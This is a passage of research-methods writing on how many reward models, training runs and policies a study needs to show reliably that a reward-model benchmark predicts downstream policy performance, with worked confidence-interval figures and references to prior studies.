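How far a reported correlation can be trusted depends most on the number of reward models tested. If the measured correlation is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.93 with nine reward models, from 0.45 to 0.85 with 30, and from 0.58 to 0.79 with 100. Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another requires even more reward models when the two benchmarks' correlations are close. The reward models should come from different developers and lineages, and researchers should report the correlation with and without the weak ones.

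Repeating training runs reduces noise, but adding reward models is often a better use of a limited number of runs. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and the random variation between runs has half the variance of the real differences between reward models. If a team uses 60 runs to train once with each of 60 reward models, noise lowers the expected correlation to 0.57, with an interval of about 0.37 to 0.72. If it instead trains three times with each of 20 reward models, the expected correlation is 0.65, but the interval widens to about 0.29 to 0.85. A sensible compromise is to use many reward models and repeat a few of the runs to estimate the noise and correct for it.

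The study should include several policies and report each separately. *PRMB* averaged the results of four policies before calculating its correlation, so a benchmark that worked for three and failed for the fourth could still have shown a high correlation. Best-of-n, DPO and online reinforcement learning also need separate results, since they use the scores differently. The researchers should set the metric, the outcome tests and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they see any results. Ideally, someone other than the benchmark's makers would run the study.

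Testing thirty reward models with three policies and two training algorithms would require 180 runs, before any repeats. That would take a lot of compute but is feasible with small policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* comes closest to this design, with 156 runs (13 reward models, four policies and three repeats), although it mainly relied on a gold reward model and used only small policies. It is hard to know whether results from policies that small carry over to much larger ones without at least a few runs with large policies.
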